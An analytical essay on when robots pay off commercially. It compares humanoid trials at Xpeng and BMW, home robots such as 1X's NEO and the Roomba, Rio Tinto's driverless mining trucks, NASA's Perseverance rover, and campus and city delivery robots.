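Some robots do catch up with people. The same 虎嗅 article describes robots from the Chinese company Robotera that handled about 100 items an hour when they started in a working logistics centre. After half a year of adjustment, they reached 1,200, a skilled worker's pace. Nobody has published what the engineers' time cost. When the article appeared in September 2026, no humanoid project had reported its price, hours, human help and savings together.

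Robot makers often point to labour shortages. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told investors that companies are bringing production home while older workers retire and younger ones avoid such jobs, according to *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026). Agility benefits from this argument, but the point is reasonable. In the model, a shortage raises V, so a robot can make more mistakes and still be worth using. But labour shortages can't explain why robots work in some places and not others. Most rich countries are short of staff to care for old people, yet suppliers sell very few home-care robots.

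The Chinese carmaker Xpeng came close to testing this question directly. For a year it tried its humanoid robot, IRON, on its own assembly line, where the environment was controlled and there was no customer to persuade. The robot tightened screws with a power tool, which Xpeng considered the easiest human job to replace. Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025) reports that it did worse than employees, especially on cost, because repairs and replacement parts were so expensive. Xpeng decided to use its humanoids first as guides, receptionists and sales staff in its own premises. The first are due in its shops in early 2027, according to eWeek's *China’s XPENG Plans Humanoid Robot Mass Production by 2026*.

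A controlled environment was not enough for IRON to do better on the assembly line than in a showroom full of visitors. People and industrial machines already did the assembly work well, while a receptionist robot has to do little except walk, talk and attract attention.

### What a household buys

A household needs a robot for a few minutes each of many tasks. At $499 a month, 1X's NEO costs about $115 a week, so it would have to save nearly six hours of housework a week to cover its price if the owner values that time at $20 an hour. Those six hours might consist of 15 different chores, each with its own objects and ways to go wrong. A factory can spread the cost of teaching a robot one task over thousands of hours of work, while 1X has to spread the cost of teaching each chore over many homes, no two of which are alike.

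Households also can't measure the return on a robot, because having the beds made doesn't raise their income. So buyers compare the robot with other uses for $20,000, such as hiring a cleaner for 1,000 hours.

Price mattered a great deal in the one home market where robots succeeded. Colossus reports that the first Roomba cost $199, less than a tenth of the price of early rivals that could map a room, and that iRobot sold a million within two years. The rivals worked on the same floors and had more information about them. A low price alone isn't enough. Amazon's Astro and Bosch's Kuri, home robots that cost around $1,000 and did a bit of everything, failed because a smart speaker or a security camera did most of the same things equally well.

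### Unstructured places without people

Robots have worked for years in places much rougher than a pavement. Driverless tractors till fields, and operators on ships steer robots that repair pipelines on the sea floor. Nearly all of these places, like a work cell, have hardly anybody in them.

Iron mining in Western Australia is a good example. In January 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto reported that its driverless trucks had moved a billion tonnes of material since trials began in 2008 without injuring anyone. It estimated that each truck had worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, at about 15% lower cost. A loaded truck weighs around 500 tonnes, and at 50 km/h it has some 48 million joules of kinetic energy, about 240 times as much as a robotaxi at 30 mph.

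Driverless mining trucks operate in dust and heat, on roads that move as the pit grows. But the company decides who may enter, and staff vehicles carry transmitters that send their positions to the trucks. The mine is semi-structured, mostly because the company controls the people in it.

Mars is a clearer case because nobody has prepared the terrain there for robots. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, so nobody can steer NASA's Perseverance rover around a rock in real time. In its first Martian year (687 days) after landing in 2021, the rover's navigation software handled 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove. The rover averaged 26 metres a day, a distance a delivery robot covers in 17 seconds.

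Perseverance is a counterexample to the simple versions of both the cost argument and the control argument. A failure could end a mission that cost about $2.7 billion, and no technician can come to help, so by the table of prices above, the rover should not have been sent. It works because V is also enormous, since no person can do the job at any wage, and because the rover can make failures rare by taking its time. At its top speed of about 4 centimetres a second, it has less than one joule of kinetic energy. Because the rocks don't move, it can stop in front of one for as long as it needs to compute its next move.

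A pavement robot delivering food can't take its time deciding what to do, because people keep moving and the food gets cold. This suggests that messy surroundings are less of an obstacle than surroundings that change faster than the robot can work them out, and people cause most of those changes. Robots can still work in occupied places where the worst likely failure would do little harm, as tray carriers do in full restaurants and vacuums do around pets.

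### Should delivery robots start on campuses or in cities?

If cost matters as much as control, the easiest place to operate may not be the best place to start. Coco's founders make this argument about university campuses. Zach Rash, the chief executive, says in the interview with Asplund that other companies first asked where the self-driving software of 2017 would work, then looked for a business there. Rash thinks carrying food a hundred feet from a dining hall solves no great problem and pays only because the university and the students' parents subsidise it. Dense city streets are harder, but restaurants and delivery platforms there already pay a lot for couriers.

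If Rash is right, campus robots will run out of worthwhile customers, and Starship's move from campuses to cities fits that well. But Starship has reported many times more deliveries than Coco, and its years on campuses may have made the move possible. Waymo also opened to the public on the wide, dry roads around Phoenix before opening in San Francisco. Both companies practiced in an easy place, then moved or expanded to places with more paying customers.

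Delivery robots have not proved profitable on dense streets either. Rash says Coco makes money on its deliveries, but the company publishes no accounts to confirm this. Serve, which also works in cities, earned about $32 a day for each active robot in the second quarter of 2026. Rash hopes one remote operator can watch ten robots. At $20 an hour for a ten-hour day, the operator alone would cost $20 a day per robot.

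### Should humanoids start in factories or homes?

TechTalks' *The path to home robots starts on the factory floor* argues for starting in factories because robots can log many hours in an orderly place while their makers improve the hardware and lower the price. Sturdier, cheaper robots can then go into homes.

1X has chosen to put its robots in homes, mainly for the data. According to TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025), a summary of an interview, the company believes a robot learns nothing more from a factory after about 20 to 30 hours, because every hour is much like the last. Homes keep supplying new layouts, objects and interruptions. In Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says that "intelligence comes from diversity of thought".

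The evidence supports 1X's view that varied data is valuable. In unfamiliar homes, Physical Intelligence's robots benefited most from recordings made in many other homes. But a company doesn't need to sell robots to households to get such data. Figure's large improvement in unfamiliar homes came from recordings of people, who will make them without owning a $20,000 robot.

The factory strategy has the longer record, in hours worked and parts moved, but there is little sign yet that this work prepares a robot for homes. Figure has reported no comparable improvement from loading sheet metal at BMW. Factory work is more likely to lead to hardware that lasts. In November 2025, Xpeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, still expected robots to work in factories before homes, although his company's own factory trial had failed. He guessed three to five years for industrial work and five to ten for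 homes.

### One machine for many jobs, or one for each

Humanoids compete with other robots as well as with people. Desai (2026), in *Its Robots Cost 18× More Per Task Than a $1,900/Month Alternative*, estimates that a humanoid moves a tote for $0.53 to $1.05, while a purpose-built warehouse robot does it for about $0.035, which is 15 to 30 times cheaper. The article is on a little-known site and relies on trial data, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. It is plausible that the purpose-built robot is cheaper, because wheels are simpler than legs and a machine built for totes doesn't need general-purpose hands.

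Supporters of humanoids reply that the comparison should cover many jobs. TechTalks cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that one general platform will eventually beat many specialised ones, since a software update can give it new skills. For a workshop with ten different jobs, each taking 200 hours a year, ten fixed cells at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million. One Digit that could do all ten would cost about $400,000 over five years. For only one job, the $150,000 cell would be much cheaper.

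Humanoid robots make the most financial sense where the work changes often, but today they perform best when the task stays the same. Digit at GXO and Figure 02 at BMW each did one repetitive job, so these deployments can't show whether a humanoid's versatility is worth paying for.

Sunday Robotics and Galbot take a middle course by putting arms on a wheeled base. This keeps much of the flexibility of a legged robot and loses only the ability to handle stairs and rough ground. Robots don't need legs in warehouses, in shops or on most single floors of a house.

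Sales don't yet settle whether the reason is control of the environment or cost. Purpose-built transport robots still far outsell humanoids. Humanoid shipments quadrupled in 2026, but *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms, where nobody compares their cost per tote with a conveyor's.
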